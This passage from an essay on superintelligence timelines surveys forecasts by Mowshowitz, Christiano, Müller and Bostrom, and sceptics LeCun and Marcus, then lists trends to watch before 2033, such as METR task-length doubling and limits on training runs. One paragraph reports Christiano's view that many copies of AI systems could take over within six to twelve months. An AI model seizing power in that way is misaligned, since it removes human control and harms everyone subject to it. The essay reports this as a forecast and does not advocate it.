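| Superhuman AI researcher | fully automate AI research | too narrow |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | match the best experts in nearly all mental work | as good as the best, not much better |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceed the best humans by twice their lead over a typical professional | about the same |

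The project updated its forecasts in November 2026, after METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Discussing the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the project does. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. He calls such a system superintelligence, although in Bostrom's sense it would only be a likely route to superintelligence.

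The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed and, according to Mowshowitz, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. That is not a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense either, because many copies of a system might seize power without outdoing the best humans in every field.

To turn any of these dates into one for superintelligence, a forecaster has to assume how long it takes to get there from human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers were a 10% chance that superintelligence follows within two years and a 75% chance that it follows within thirty. A straight line between those answers gives a chance of about 12% by 2033. If AI research instead speeds itself up within months, the chance could be over 90%. There is still little evidence about how long this last stage would take.

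Two prominent sceptics doubt that today's methods will ever produce superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, argues that language models learn too little about how the physical world works, and he wants to build systems that learn it from video and other sensory data. His objection is only to the language-model route, so Bostrom's date could still hold if he is right and his own approach works quickly.

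Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks remain unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books, making Nobel-quality discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Recent results on the proofs favour Brundage. Marcus can still point to AI's writing, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196* as remarkably bad.

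### What to watch before 2033

The length of tasks that models can finish is the easiest trend to follow. A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a work week, or 5.6 doublings. If the length continues to double every 3.6 months, models will finish year-long tasks by about the middle of 2028, and tasks that would take a person a thirty-year career by early 2030. If each doubling takes a year from now on, those dates become the middle of 2032 and 2037. A superintelligent system should be able to finish long tasks, but it would also have to do them better than the best human.

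Other measures can show whether the gains carry over to work without a clear right answer. The cut-offs in this table are partly a matter of judgement, but each can be checked:

| Measure | Late 2026 | Raises the odds | Lowers the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of task length (METR) | 3.6 months | under 6 months through 2028 | over a year by 2028 |
| Models that meet Epoch AI's employee standard | 0 of 6 | most new models by 2028 | none by 2030 |
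| AI-designed evaluations that METR staff find useful | none | more than colleagues produce | still none by 2030 |
| Questions right on five attempts out of five | 62.5% | over 99% by 2029 | under 80% in 2029 |

The second and third rows deserve the most weight. METR's doubling time could stay short because companies train models on tasks that programs can check, even if the models' judgement doesn't improve. If METR's own researchers preferred a model to their colleagues for designing new tests, that would be much harder to explain away. The odds would also rise considerably if Naam's figures from inside the companies began to catch up with METR's.

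In mathematics, the next thing to look for is a major theorem that AI proves without a person choosing the problem or the approach, with the full working record published so that others can confirm it. In the natural sciences, it would be a series of important AI discoveries that independent laboratories reproduce. If AI produces a long run of new proofs but no comparable results in biology or physics, that would suggest its creativity depends on having an automatic checker.

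Part of general wisdom can also be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with the best human forecasters on questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers. A system that beat those forecasters by a wide margin, year after year and on many subjects, would have shown better judgement about the world than anyone alive. Researchers would first have to build a test for social skills, such as a year-long trial in which people work under either an AI manager or an excellent human one without knowing which.

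Governments and companies could also choose to change the date. The pauses of 2026 were short, so the size of the largest training run is the figure to watch. If an agreement that outsiders could verify kept that size from growing for two years, superintelligence by 2033 would become less likely, even if every other trend in the table had supported that date.
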